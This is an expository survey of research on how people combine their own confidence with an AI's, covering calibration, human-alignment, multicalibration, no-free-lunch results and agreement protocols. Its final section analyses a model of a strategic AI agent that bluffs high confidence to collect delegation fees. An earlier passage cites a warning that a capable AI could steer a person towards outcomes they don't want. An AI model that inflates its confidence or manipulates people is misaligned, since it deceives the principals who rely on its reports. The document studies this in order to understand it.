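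Now suppose that the four combinations of confidence are equally common, and that applicants repay at these rates.

| | Officer's confidence low | Officer's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AI's confidence 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the top row averages 0.4 and the bottom row 0.6. A good interview is a good sign among people with weak applications but a bad sign among those with strong ones, perhaps because some of the most charming applicants have forged their documents.

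The best rule is to lend when exactly one of the two confidences is high. It is right in 80%, 60%, 80% and 60% of cases in the four cells, or 70% overall. But it isn't one of the six monotone rules, because the officer has to refuse applicants when both confidences are high.

| Rule | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Never lend | 50% |
| Lend only if both confidences are high | 45% |
| Lend if the officer's confidence is high | 50% |
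| Lend if the AI's confidence is 0.6 | 60% |
| Lend unless both confidences are low | 65% |
| Always lend | 50% |

The best of them is right 65% of the time, and choosing between them at random can't improve on that. The officer still does better than by following the AI alone, but is right 5 percentage points less often than with the best rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a person with a monotone rule "rational", which is an odd word to use, because an officer who knew the table and maximised expected utility would not follow such a rule. Their argument makes more sense as a claim about what people are likely to discover. To find the best rule, the officer would have to notice that their own good impressions are a bad sign, but only when the AI is also optimistic.

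### Why calibration doesn't prevent this

By Theorem 3 of the paper, there are infinitely many situations like this one, where the AI is perfectly calibrated and the event is at least as likely when the person is more confident, yet every monotone rule does worse than the best rule. The officer in the table only just meets the condition on the person, because applicants repay half the time at either level of the officer's confidence. The problem remains in the paper's smallest example, which has three levels of confidence each for the person and the AI, even though the person's confidence there is informative by itself.

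The proof needs only two cells with the same AI confidence. In the first, the person is less confident, but the event's probability is above the break-even probability. In the second, the person is more confident, but the event's probability is below break-even. A person following a monotone rule says yes at least as often in the second cell as in the first. If they say yes more often in the second, swapping the two frequencies improves the results in both cells. If the frequencies are equal, the person can gain by saying yes more often in the first cell or less often in the second. The bottom row of the table is such a pair, with event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and a break-even probability of 0.5. Calibration allows this pair because it fixes only the average of the row.

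Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can persist even if the AI's confidence is the true probability of the event given everything the AI can observe. In the loan example, 0.4 and 0.6 may be exactly the rates at which people with weak and strong written applications repay. More training on written applications wouldn't solve the problem, because the reversal comes from the interviews.

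This existence proof shows that calibration is not always enough, but it doesn't show how common such situations are or how much people lose in them. If someone ignores their own opinion and decides only by the AI's number, calibration is enough to make a simple cut-off the best use of that number, as in the umbrella example. In that case, though, there is little reason to involve a person.

### Human-alignment

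An AI's confidence *B* is perfectly human-aligned with a person's confidence *H* if the event is never less likely when both are higher. Writing *Y* = 1 for the event, this means that

$$P(Y=1 \mid B=b, H=h) \le P(Y=1 \mid B=b', H=h')$$

whenever *b* ≤ *b*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′. The *maximum alignment error* (MAE) is the largest violation:

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\, b \le b'} \left[P(Y=1 \mid B=b, H=h) - P(Y=1 \mid B=b', H=h')\right].$$

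In the loan table, the worst violation is the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 in the bottom row, so the MAE is 0.4.

Theorem 5 is the positive result. If the alignment error is at most α, some monotone rule comes within

$$\alpha\left(g+\tfrac{3}{2}k\right)$$

of the best rule's expected utility, where *g* is again the gain from saying yes when the event happens and *k* the cost of saying yes when it doesn't. (The paper's definition of α also lets a small share of cases, up to α/2 at each level of the person's confidence, break the condition by more.) With perfect alignment, α is zero and a monotone rule is optimal.

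For each level of the person's confidence, the proof sets a cut-off at the lowest AI confidence for which saying yes is worthwhile at that level or a lower one. The cut-off can't rise as the person becomes more confident, so saying yes whenever the AI's confidence is at or above it is a monotone rule. Under perfect alignment, the event is at least as likely in every cell above the cut-off as in the cell that determined it, so saying yes is right in those cells too. With an alignment error of α, the probability in those cells can fall below break-even, but by at most α.

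The bound is very loose. With payoffs of 1 and 0, it is 2.5α, which permits a loss of 100 percentage points for the loan table, where the actual loss is 5 points. Even an MAE of 0.06 would permit a loss of 15 points, so the theorem is informative mainly when alignment is close to perfect.

Alignment depends as much on the person as on the AI. Suppose another officer's interviews work differently, so the two numbers in the bottom row are swapped.

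| | Officer's confidence low | Officer's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AI's confidence 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The AI and its calibration are unchanged, but it is now perfectly aligned with the officer. The rule of lending whenever the officer's confidence is high is monotone and right 70% of the time, and no other rule does better. A bank that had measured the AI's alignment with its first officer would have learned little about its alignment with the second.

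The second officer's best rule, though, doesn't use the AI at all. An AI that always gave the base rate would also be perfectly aligned with anyone whose own confidence was reliable. Human-alignment makes it possible to use an AI's confidence well in a natural way, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI provides any useful information.

### Calibrating against the person's confidence

To achieve alignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in research on algorithmic fairness. A multicalibrated AI is calibrated within each of many subgroups, not only on average. Here, each subgroup contains the cases where the person had the same level of confidence. For example, if the AI gives applicants a 70% chance of repaying, then 70% repay among those for whom the officer's confidence was low, and 70% repay among those for whom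 it was high.

It is easy to see why this is sufficient. Suppose that within each subgroup the AI's confidence is never more than α/2 away from the true frequency. Then, if *b* ≤ *b*′,

$$P(Y=1 \mid b,h) \le b + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le b' + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le P(Y=1 \mid b',h') + \alpha,$$

so the alignment error is at most α. The argument doesn't even use the order of *h* and *h*′.

In the first loan table, a multicalibrated AI could give 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 in the four cells. The officer could then lend whenever the AI's number was above 0.5 and be right 70% of the time. But the AI would need to know the officer's confidence before giving its own, so the officer would have to record a sincere opinion first.

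Perfect multicalibration also means that the officer's confidence adds no information once the AI has given its number. An outcome predicted at 70% happens 70% of the time whether or not the officer was confident, so adjusting the number by instinct will only make it worse. In effect, the AI has already combined the two predictions, which is one of several ways to merge them. The officer's judgement still matters, but as an input to the AI's prediction.

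One way to multicalibrate an existing AI is to take past cases with known outcomes and sort them by the person's confidence. Within each group, the method divides the cases into equal-sized bins by the AI's original confidence and replaces that confidence with the frequency of the event in the bin. The number of past cases needed to guarantee an error of at most α grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\alpha^2 \lambda \gamma}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\lambda\xi},$$

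where |𝓗| is the number of levels of human confidence, λ is the share of a group's cases in each bin, γ is a lower limit on the share of cases at any one level, and ξ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Halving α therefore requires four times as many cases, and a level of confidence that people rarely report makes the task much harder. Alignment is a weaker requirement than multicalibration, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that a method designed for alignment alone would need less data.

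The researchers looked for signs of the problem in existing data from 471 people in the United States who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and census records with AI advice. On average, people raised their own confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought at first, which supports the assumption of monotone rules. The cities task, where alignment was best, was the only one in which people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone.

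The other three tasks fit the theory less well. Census had by far the worst alignment, yet people with advice nearly matched the AI on a measure of how well confidence separates positive from negative cases, scoring 79.9% to the AI's 80.0%. On the much better aligned paintings task, they scored 82.0% to the AI's 86.7%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that comparing different tasks can't show whether better alignment would improve decisions on any one of them.

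### The card game

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment within a single task. Of the 703 people they recruited for an online card game, 302 supplied the data for multicalibration and the other 401 played in four groups of about 100.

Each participant played 24 rounds. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the game picked one card at random from the whole pile. Participants gave their confidence that this card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point and a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

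The AI was calibrated by design. Its confidence took twelve values, from 1/13 to 12/13. Each value appeared twice, once with a pile that had more red cards than the value implied and once with a pile that had fewer by the same amount.

The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. One group saw unbiased samples. A second group saw samples biased away from the AI's confidence. If the pile was redder than that confidence implied, each red card was four times as likely as a black one to enter the sample, and vice versa. The remaining two groups saw samples biased towards the AI's confidence, so strongly that the samples could overshoot it.

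Suppose the AI's confidence is 54% and the two piles are 45% and 63% red. With the bias towards the AI, a typical sample is roughly 70% red from the first pile and roughly 35% red from the second. People will therefore be more confident of red when red is less likely, as in the bottom row of the first loan table.

One of these last two groups got the AI's original numbers, and the other got numbers that the researchers had multicalibrated. The *expected alignment error* in the table below is the average violation over all compared pairs of cells, counting pairs without a violation as zero.

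| Cards shown | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI | 0.00065 | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI | 0.00693 | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the AI, with multicalibration | 0.00236 | 0.12 |

Among the three groups with the original AI, the group with the worst alignment had the lowest measured calibration error, at 0.036. The error was 0.055 in the unbiased group and 0.090 in the group with samples biased away from the AI.

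The researchers counted how often people's final guess was the best one, which was the majority colour in the whole pile. They separated rounds where the first guess was wrong from rounds where it was right, because biased samples misled people more often. They also excluded 61 of the 401 players because their answers to simple test rounds were unusual.

When people's first guesses were wrong, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often than the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. The evidence for this was very strong. The better-aligned groups did 1 or 2 points worse when first guesses were right, because the AI led a few more people to abandon a good answer.

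Multicalibration had a much smaller effect. It raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence was strong only for rounds where the first guess was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the odds that multicalibration had helped at all were about 5 to 2.

### What the card game confirms

The game supports the assumption about behaviour, since people were on average more likely to guess red when their own confidence or the AI's was higher. But no one played enough rounds to show whether their individual rule was monotone.

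It gives much less support to the theorems' explanation of why people lose. Theorem 5 limits the gap between the best monotone rule and the best rule of any kind, so poor alignment can lower the ceiling on what a monotone person can achieve. In an appendix to the preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that ceiling for each group. It was barely lower in the groups with worse alignment, while people's actual final guesses differed more between groups, so something other than the ceiling must have caused most of the effect.

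People may find good monotone rules more easily when the AI's confidence rarely conflicts with their own in confusing ways. That would fit the general idea of the 2023 paper, but none of its theorems is about how easily people find a rule.

Another possibility is that biasing the cards changed how often the AI could correct a mistake. When the researchers biased samples away from the AI's confidence, the bias could make the majority colour look like the minority only in rounds where the AI pointed to the right colour. A person whose first guess was wrong then had a good chance of seeing the AI disagree. When samples were biased towards the AI's confidence, a pile that was 45% red could lead both the person and the AI to red, and nothing would have prompted the person to reconsider. The researchers did find more disagreement between the AI and people's first guesses in the better-aligned groups.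 Separating right from wrong first guesses doesn't remove this problem, because the groups' wrong guesses differed in how likely the AI was to disagree with them.

The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner, because they saw samples with the same bias and only the AI's numbers differed. It is also closer to a decision a developer could make, since a hospital can adjust its AI's output but usually can't choose what evidence its doctors see to make their errors fit that output. The gain in this comparison was 2 points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer bins and more calibration data, which is plausible because multicalibration removed less than half of the maximum alignment error.

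The instructions may also have affected the results. The researchers told participants that the AI saw every card in the pile but might make unknown errors. In fact, its confidence was about as informative as seeing 13 cards, fewer than the 21 that people saw themselves. Everyone received the same instructions, so they don't explain the differences between groups. But people who knew how little information the AI had might have followed it less, which might have made those differences smaller.

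### Learning when to rely on the AI

Someone who makes many decisions with the same AI could learn from the results, even if 24 rounds is too few. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study whether alignment speeds up this learning in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. In each round of their model, the learner sees both confidences, decides, and then finds out whether the event happened. *Regret* is the total expected utility lost over *T* rounds compared with using the best rule from the start.

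Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the right decision for every combination of confidences separately. Let |𝓗| and |𝓑| be the numbers of levels of human and AI confidence. For any learning method, there is a situation in which regret grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}| \cdot |\mathcal{B}| \cdot T}.$$

Under perfect alignment, the best rule is just a cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of the person's. With four levels of human confidence and 100 of AI confidence, the learner needs 4 cut-offs instead of 400 separate decisions. Regret then grows at most in proportion to

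$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}| \cdot T \log T}.$$

The number of AI levels has disappeared, so alignment provably helps when that number is large compared with log *T*.

The method behind this result records past cases for each level of the person's confidence and uses the cut-off that would have worked best on them. Each outcome helps evaluate every cut-off, because the learner can calculate how well each would have done. The proof relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed share of cases below any cut-off is likely to be from the true share. This limit holds for all cut-offs simultaneously, however many there are.

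Another theorem in the paper is supposed to remove the dependence on the number of human levels as well, provided that number is small compared with the number of rounds. But the last inequality in the proof still contains the fourth root of the number of human levels, so the theorem seems only to weaken the dependence.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method by replaying data from the card game and the four earlier tasks in random order, 100 times each. On every task except the census one, it had lower regret than a method that learned every combination separately. None of the datasets was perfectly aligned, but the method only needs the event to become more likely as the AI's confidence rises while the person's stays the same. This weaker condition was roughly true in every dataset except the census data.

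If even the weaker condition fails, a learner who assumes alignment can be permanently worse off. In the first loan table, when the officer's confidence is high, repayment becomes less likely as the AI's confidence rises. A learner who considered only cut-offs would never get above 65%, while one who learned about each of the four cells separately would eventually reach 70%.

It can be hard to tell which situation applies because the measured error depends on how researchers group the data. For the census task, the 2023 paper reported a maximum alignment error of 0.298 using three levels of human confidence and eight of AI confidence. The 2026 paper reported 0.673 using four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence.

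The replays also involved no human learning. They show how quickly an algorithm could find good cut-offs in these data, but a person might remember a few striking cases and forget the rest. The explicit bound in the proof doesn't help predict how long learning would take. With four levels of human confidence, it takes nearly 9,000 decisions before the bound is better than assuming that every decision goes as badly as possible. The replays suggest that an algorithm may learn much faster than that.

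The theorem also requires the learner to see the outcome whatever they decide, which is a further difficulty for the loan officer. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive will still find out whether the infection was resistant, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps in such cases. They also assume that the AI and its alignment with the person stay fixed, so an officer who has learned when to rely on one version of an AI may have to start again after an update.

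## Combining a person's prediction with an AI's

The loan officer could have made better decisions with a table of how often applicants repay at each combination of the officer's confidence and the AI's. People rarely have such a table, so they use a general rule, such as averaging the two predictions. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost every such rule sometimes does worse than both the person and the AI would alone, even if both are calibrated.

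### The no-free-lunch theorem

In their model, *n* parties each give a calibrated probability that something is true, and someone has to answer yes or no. A party deciding alone answers yes if its probability is above 50%. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. A *collaboration strategy* is a deterministic function

$$C: [0,1]^n \to \{0,1\},$$

which turns the *n* probabilities into one answer, with 1 meaning yes. Averaging the probabilities and rounding is one example, and following the most confident party is another. A *collaboration setting* *S* is a population of cases together with parties whose probabilities are calibrated on it. The strategy is *reliable* if

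$$\text{acc}_C(S) \ge \min_i \text{acc}_i(S) \quad \text{for every setting } S,$$

so it never does worse than the least accurate party. This is a low bar. People usually hope for *complementarity*, where the team beats each of its members, though Peng and colleagues note that most studies of human-AI teams don't find it.

A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, except possibly when some party's probability is exactly 0 or 1. If the favoured party's probability is exactly 50%, the strategy must break the tie the same way every time. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

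Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess the same 32 patients for an infection.

| Number of patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Number infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 12 |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 12 |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 1 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of having the infection, and 12 of them have it. The doctor gives another four a 25% chance, and one of them has it. Alone, the doctor and the AI would each make four mistakes. But the average of 80% and 25% is 52.5%, so someone who averages their predictions will answer yes for six healthy patients. Following whichever is more confident also leads to six mistakes, because 80% is further from 50% than 25% is.

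Anyone who had this table could avoid every mistake by answering no whenever one probability is 80% and the other is 25%. But calibration alone doesn't justify this rule. At another hospital, the doctor might give 80% and the AI 25% to four patients who all have the infection. Both would still be calibrated if the doctor also gave 80% to one healthy patient to whom the AI gave 0%, and the AI also gave 25% to 12 healthy patients to whom the doctor gave 0%.

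The proof builds a population like the one in the table for any strategy that doesn't always follow the same party. Such a strategy must contradict the AI for some pair of probabilities and the doctor for some pair. Averaging contradicts the AI when the doctor gives 80% and the AI 25%, so the proof includes cases with those probabilities in which the right answer is no, and averaging gets them wrong. It then adds cases in which the right answer is yes, to keep both parties calibrated. In some of these the doctor still gives 80% but the AI gives 100%, and in the others the AI still gives 25% but the doctor gives 100%. The top three rows of the table show this population.

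The strategy is wrong in every trap case. The doctor, who would also answer yes there, is wrong only in those cases and so does at least as well as the strategy. The AI is right in the trap cases and wrong only about infected patients to whom it gives 25%. There must be fewer of them than trap cases, since otherwise a calibrated AI would have given at least 50%. The AI therefore does strictly better than the strategy. The bottom three rows do the same for the doctor, and in the combined population the strategy is worse than both. (Probabilities of exactly 50% need a separate argument.)

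The theorem makes an exception for certainty because a calibrated party that gives a probability of 100% is always right, whatever anyone else thinks. The doctor can therefore decide alone unless the AI is certain, and can only gain by deferring when it is. A probability of 99% isn't enough, because if the doctor gives 100 patients a 99% chance of being ill and one is healthy, that patient may be the only one about whom the AI disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest having one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. This seems sensible, but nobody can confirm from a finite record that an AI's certain answers are always right.

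The result also depends on measuring performance by the number of mistakes. Under squared error, averaging the two predictions is reliable, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. The theorem covers only deterministic strategies. Tossing a coin to decide whom to follow is reliable too, because its expected accuracy is halfway between the two parties'. Neither method is guaranteed to outperform the better party.

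More information about the parties can provide such a guarantee. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But a doctor and an AI that have examined the same scan may well make the same mistakes. The alternative to assuming independence is to collect data on how the two sets of predictions jointly relate to outcomes. Measuring the human-alignment of an AI's confidence requires the same data.

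### From Aumann's theorem to calibrated conversations

A much older result seems to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose two ideal reasoners have a *common prior*, meaning the same credences before either has any private evidence. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if their current credences in an event are *common knowledge*, so that each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, the credences must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the reasoners keep telling each other their latest credence, they will agree after finitely many rounds, as long as the world has finitely many possible states. In 2005, Scott Aaronson proved that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement doesn't depend on how complicated the subject is.

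A doctor and an AI system never share a complete and correct prior, and updating one perfectly would usually take too much calculation to be possible. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) show that calibration can replace the shared prior and perfect updating. Their protocol runs over a long series of cases, one per "day", and the parties learn the outcome at the end of each day.

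Suppose an AI and a doctor are predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, and they stop once their predictions are within 5 percentage points of each other. In round 1, the AI, which has the patient's records, predicts 70%. In round 2, the doctor, who has examined the patient, predicts 40%. They are 30 points apart, so the AI revises its prediction to 50% in round 3. The doctor answers 48% in round 4, and the conversation ends. A month later, both find out whether the patient returned and can use that information in later conversations.

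The condition on each party is *conversation calibration*. Write *p*ₜᵏ for the prediction in round *k* of day *t*, and *y*ₜ for the outcome. Whoever speaks in round *k* must satisfy

$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[p_t^{k}=v]\;\mathbb{1}[p_t^{k-1}=v']\,(p_t^{k}-y_t)=0$$

for all values *v* and *v*′, where the sum covers the days that reach round *k* and each bracketed term is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. So of the patients to whom the doctor gives 40% right after the AI gave 70%, 40% must return. This is the multicalibration that would have helped the loan officer, except that it applies to both parties and to every reply. The full version groups the other party's predictions into narrow ranges and tolerates small errors. An ideal reasoner with a correct prior would meet the condition, but so can much simpler ones, because it involves only the two latest predictions and not the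 whole conversation.

The bound on the number of rounds comes from squared error. On the days when the AI gave 70% and the doctor replied with 40%, the event happens 40% of the time. The AI's average squared error on those days is therefore 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33, and the doctor's is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the 30-point gap. In general, a reply that differs from the previous prediction by at least ε improves the average squared error by at least ε². If more than a share δ of all days are still in disagreement, each round improves the overall average by at least ε²δ. Squared error can't exceed 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. Once there have been enough days for errors in calibration to become small, the paper's bound is

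$$K \le \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds on all but a share δ of days.

These guarantees are weak at any realistic scale. For agreement within 10 points (ε = 0.1) on 90% of days (δ = 0.1), the bound is 2,000 rounds, and the number of days needed is on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³), or a billion. Real conversations might be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The bound on rounds falls to roughly 1/(εδ) if the parties instead exchange recommended actions, such as treatments, and stop when each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own. That is 100 rounds if ε and δ are both 0.1 and payoffs range from 0 to 1.

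Developers can make sure that an AI is conversation-calibrated. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes any existing model, leaves its opening prediction unchanged, and learns from past outcomes how to reply to each range of human predictions in each round. The algorithm works however the person behaves, and in the long run its replies are at least as accurate on average as the predictions they answer. But no algorithm makes the person conversation-calibrated, and a person who isn't may undo the improvement in the next round or never agree with the AI.

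### When agreement pools what both parties know

A person and an AI can agree on a prediction even when their combined information would give a better one. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. The person can see one valve and the AI the other. Both give a 50% chance of failure, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's prediction, although the positions of the two valves together would show whether the machine will fail.

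*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which this can't happen, called the *weak learning condition*. It involves three sets of prediction rules: those that use only the person's information, those that use only the AI's, and joint rules that use both. The condition holds if, in every possible population of cases, whenever some joint rule has a lower squared error than the best constant prediction, so does some rule that uses only one party's information. The valves violate this condition if every possible joint rule is included, because the combined information settles the answer but neither valve is useful by itself.

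The theorem also requires a stronger form of conversation calibration. Among days with the same pair of latest predictions, no rule based on the speaker's own information may predict better than the speaker did. If both parties meet this requirement, the weak learning condition holds, and conversations can get longer as the days go by, then in the long run the average squared error of the final predictions will be no higher than that of the best joint rule.

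To see why, suppose the parties have more or less agreed but some joint rule still beats them. Then there must be some prediction, say 60%, for which the joint rule does better than any constant prediction on the days they settled on it. By the weak learning condition, a rule that uses only one party's information also does better than a constant prediction on those days, but that party should already have been using that rule.

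Weighted sums of the available information satisfy the condition as long as the weights are bounded. Two parties can therefore match the best weighted sum of everything they know without showing each other any of it. But no weighted sum helps predict the valve failures, so there the theorem guarantees only that the parties will do as well as predicting 50%. Progress may also be slow. For ideal reasoners, the paper's bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to *K* to the power −1/6, where *K* is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

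### Why both results are true

Peng and colleagues consider a strategy fixed in advance and applied once, to predictions whose joint behaviour is unknown. The agreement protocols drop both restrictions, and dropping each one makes a difference.

People can learn from outcomes how their predictions and the AI's behave together. A doctor who has seen the outcomes for enough patients like those in the infection table will learn that nobody has the infection when the doctor's first impression is 80% and the AI gives 25%. The doctor can then reply with 0%, and no further exchange is needed. In Aumann's theorem, the common prior takes the place of outcomes because it already fully specifies how the two parties' evidence is related.

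Sometimes even full knowledge of the joint behaviour isn't enough without a conversation. Suppose the reading on a gas sensor goes up by one if there is a leak and by one if the cleaners have used solvent, and each happens on half of all days, independently. The AI sees only the reading, and the person knows only whether the cleaners used solvent. The person always puts the chance of a leak at 50%. The AI is certain when the reading is 0 or 2 and says 50% when it is 1, so it is right 75% of the time. No way of combining the two predictions can do better, because both are 50% whenever the reading is 1.

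But if the AI gives its prediction first, a person who understands the sensor can tell from the 50% that the reading is 1. If the cleaners used solvent, there is no leak; otherwise there is. The person can now use their evidence, which was useless before the AI's prediction, to reply with 0% or 100%, and the AI can adopt that answer. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for weighted sums, and say their protocol gets around the no-free-lunch theorem through interaction.

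The two groups mostly measure success differently, but that doesn't explain the contrast between them. The agreement results are mainly about squared error, for which averaging was already reliable. However, the version in which parties exchange actions guarantees an improvement in average payoff, and the payoff can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### What the person has to do

The protocol is demanding for the person. In every round, they must give a probability or an action, take the AI's latest message into account, and avoid being systematically wrong after any particular message. If each party's probabilities are grouped into ten ranges, the person has 100 combinations to get right in each round. They must also see the outcome of every case, which the loan officer can't do.

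No published study seems to have tested these agreement protocols with human participants. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tested conversation calibration on pairs of AI agents. Each agent saw half the cells of a small maze, and the two exchanged messages about the next move over four rounds. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. When the researchers corrected the probabilities using outcomes from 100 other mazes, the success rate at least doubled for every model.

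Not all of that gain came from better communication about uncertainty. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and for GPT-5.4-nano, a crude correction that replaced predictions of up or left worked about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction was slightly better. Shi and colleagues also show that exchanging actions can lose information. In one of their constructed examples, ideal reasoners who exchange probabilities pool everything they know, while those who exchange actions keep repeating the first speaker's choice, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

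Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, object that agreement protocols treat the person and the AI as equals, although the person is accountable for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI. Their alternative makes no assumptions about the person. The AI gives a set of possible answers, and an algorithm adjusts the set's size after each case to limit how often the set leaves out a right answer the person already had, or fails to supply one the person had missed.

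The researchers tested this on 50 people, who estimated the number of shapes in an image after seeing it for one second. Each guess was a range of three numbers, which people could revise after seeing the AI's set. In one version, people whose first range included the right answer abandoned it 35.3% of the time if the AI had left it out, compared with 5.1% if the AI had included it. Some of that difference may be due to harder images, which could mislead both the AI and the person. But people also abandoned right answers more often when they were randomly assigned to an AI that was allowed to leave out the right answer more often. The study shows that people respond to an AI's stated uncertainty over several rounds, but not that they can meet the calibration conditions in the agreement theorems.

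Those theorems also depend on the AI sharing what it knows, which conversation calibration doesn't guarantee. An AI could satisfy that condition by answering each of the person's predictions with how often the event has followed that prediction, while withholding everything else it knows. The stronger condition in *Collaborative Prediction* limits this withholding, but Collina and colleagues still assume that both parties participate honestly. They warn that a capable AI might use the conversation to steer a person towards an outcome the person wouldn't want.

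## When the AI gains from being trusted

The agreement protocols assume that the AI takes part honestly. But if a developer earns money whenever someone relies on its AI system, the system may have learned to exaggerate its confidence. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an AI agent that knows its exact chance of success and wants the principal to give it the work, whether or not it will do it well. Better calibration can't solve this problem, because the agent's private estimate is already perfect.

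### Players, payoffs and timing

A principal has a task worth *r* if completed. The principal can do it personally, which always works but takes effort worth *e*, or delegate it to an agent for a fee *c*, which is smaller than *e*. The agent may fail, and it keeps the fee either way.

In each round, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and so whether its chance of success is high or low. It then reports high or low confidence, and the principal decides whether to delegate. The principal can find out whether the agent would succeed only by delegating the task.

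If the chance of success is *p*, delegating is worth *rp* − *c* and doing the task personally is worth *r* − *e*. The principal should therefore delegate when

$$p > 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}.$$

Suppose *r* is 10, *e* is 4 and *c* is 1, so the threshold is 0.7. If the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, a principal who could tell them apart would delegate only the easy ones.

The principal is unsure of both the agent's honesty and its ability, which is the share of tasks that the agent finds easy. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever it expects to bring in the most fees. A single report can move the principal's beliefs about honesty and ability in opposite directions. For instance, if strategic agents always claim high confidence, a report of low confidence proves that the agent is honest but suggests that it finds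 many tasks hard.

### The trust index

Suppose 60% of tasks are easy, half of agents are honest, and the rest always claim high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, the principal gets high reports on all 60 easy ones and on 20 of the 40 hard ones. After a high report, the chance of success is

$$\tfrac{60}{80} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{20}{80} \times 0.3 = 0.75,$$

so the principal should delegate. If no agents are honest, all 100 tasks get high reports, the chance of success is only 66%, and the principal should do the work personally.

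The *trust index*, Ψ, summarises this calculation. It is the share of tasks that are easy, divided by the share that are hard and belong to a strategic agent. Here it is 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 3. A high report is good enough to act on, even if every strategic agent bluffs, when the index is at least

$$\Psi^* = \frac{\rho^*-\rho^-}{\rho^+-\rho^*} = \frac{0.7-0.3}{0.9-0.7} = 2,$$

where ρ\* is the delegation threshold and ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the chances of success on easy and hard tasks. With no honest agents the index is 1.5. It reaches 2 when a quarter of agents are honest.

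Arghal and colleagues use the index to divide the final round into four regions. In the *conditional trust* region, above Ψ\*, the principal delegates after a high report, and every strategic agent sends one. In the *distrust* region, below Ψ\*, the principal never delegates, whatever the report. On the boundary, the principal is indifferent after a high report and may delegate with any probability.

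The fourth region, *blind trust*, lies inside the conditional trust region and allows another equilibrium, in which the principal delegates no matter what the agent reports. Suppose 75% of tasks are easy, half of agents are honest, and strategic agents report the opposite of the truth. The chance of success is then 75% after either report, so the principal always delegates. Strategic agents get the fee whatever they say, so they have no reason to change their reports. This equilibrium can't exist if nearly all agents are honest, because a low report would then be strong evidence of a hard task.

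### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium when agents are strategic. Suppose it were. The principal would believe the reports, so it would delegate after a high one and not after a low one. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence and collect the fee. If it failed, the principal would think that an agent with a 90% chance of success had been unlucky, so the failure would not damage its reputation for honesty. The high report would even make it look more able, since able agents have more easy tasks. Admitting low confidence would lose the fee and make the agent look less able, so it would do better to bluff.

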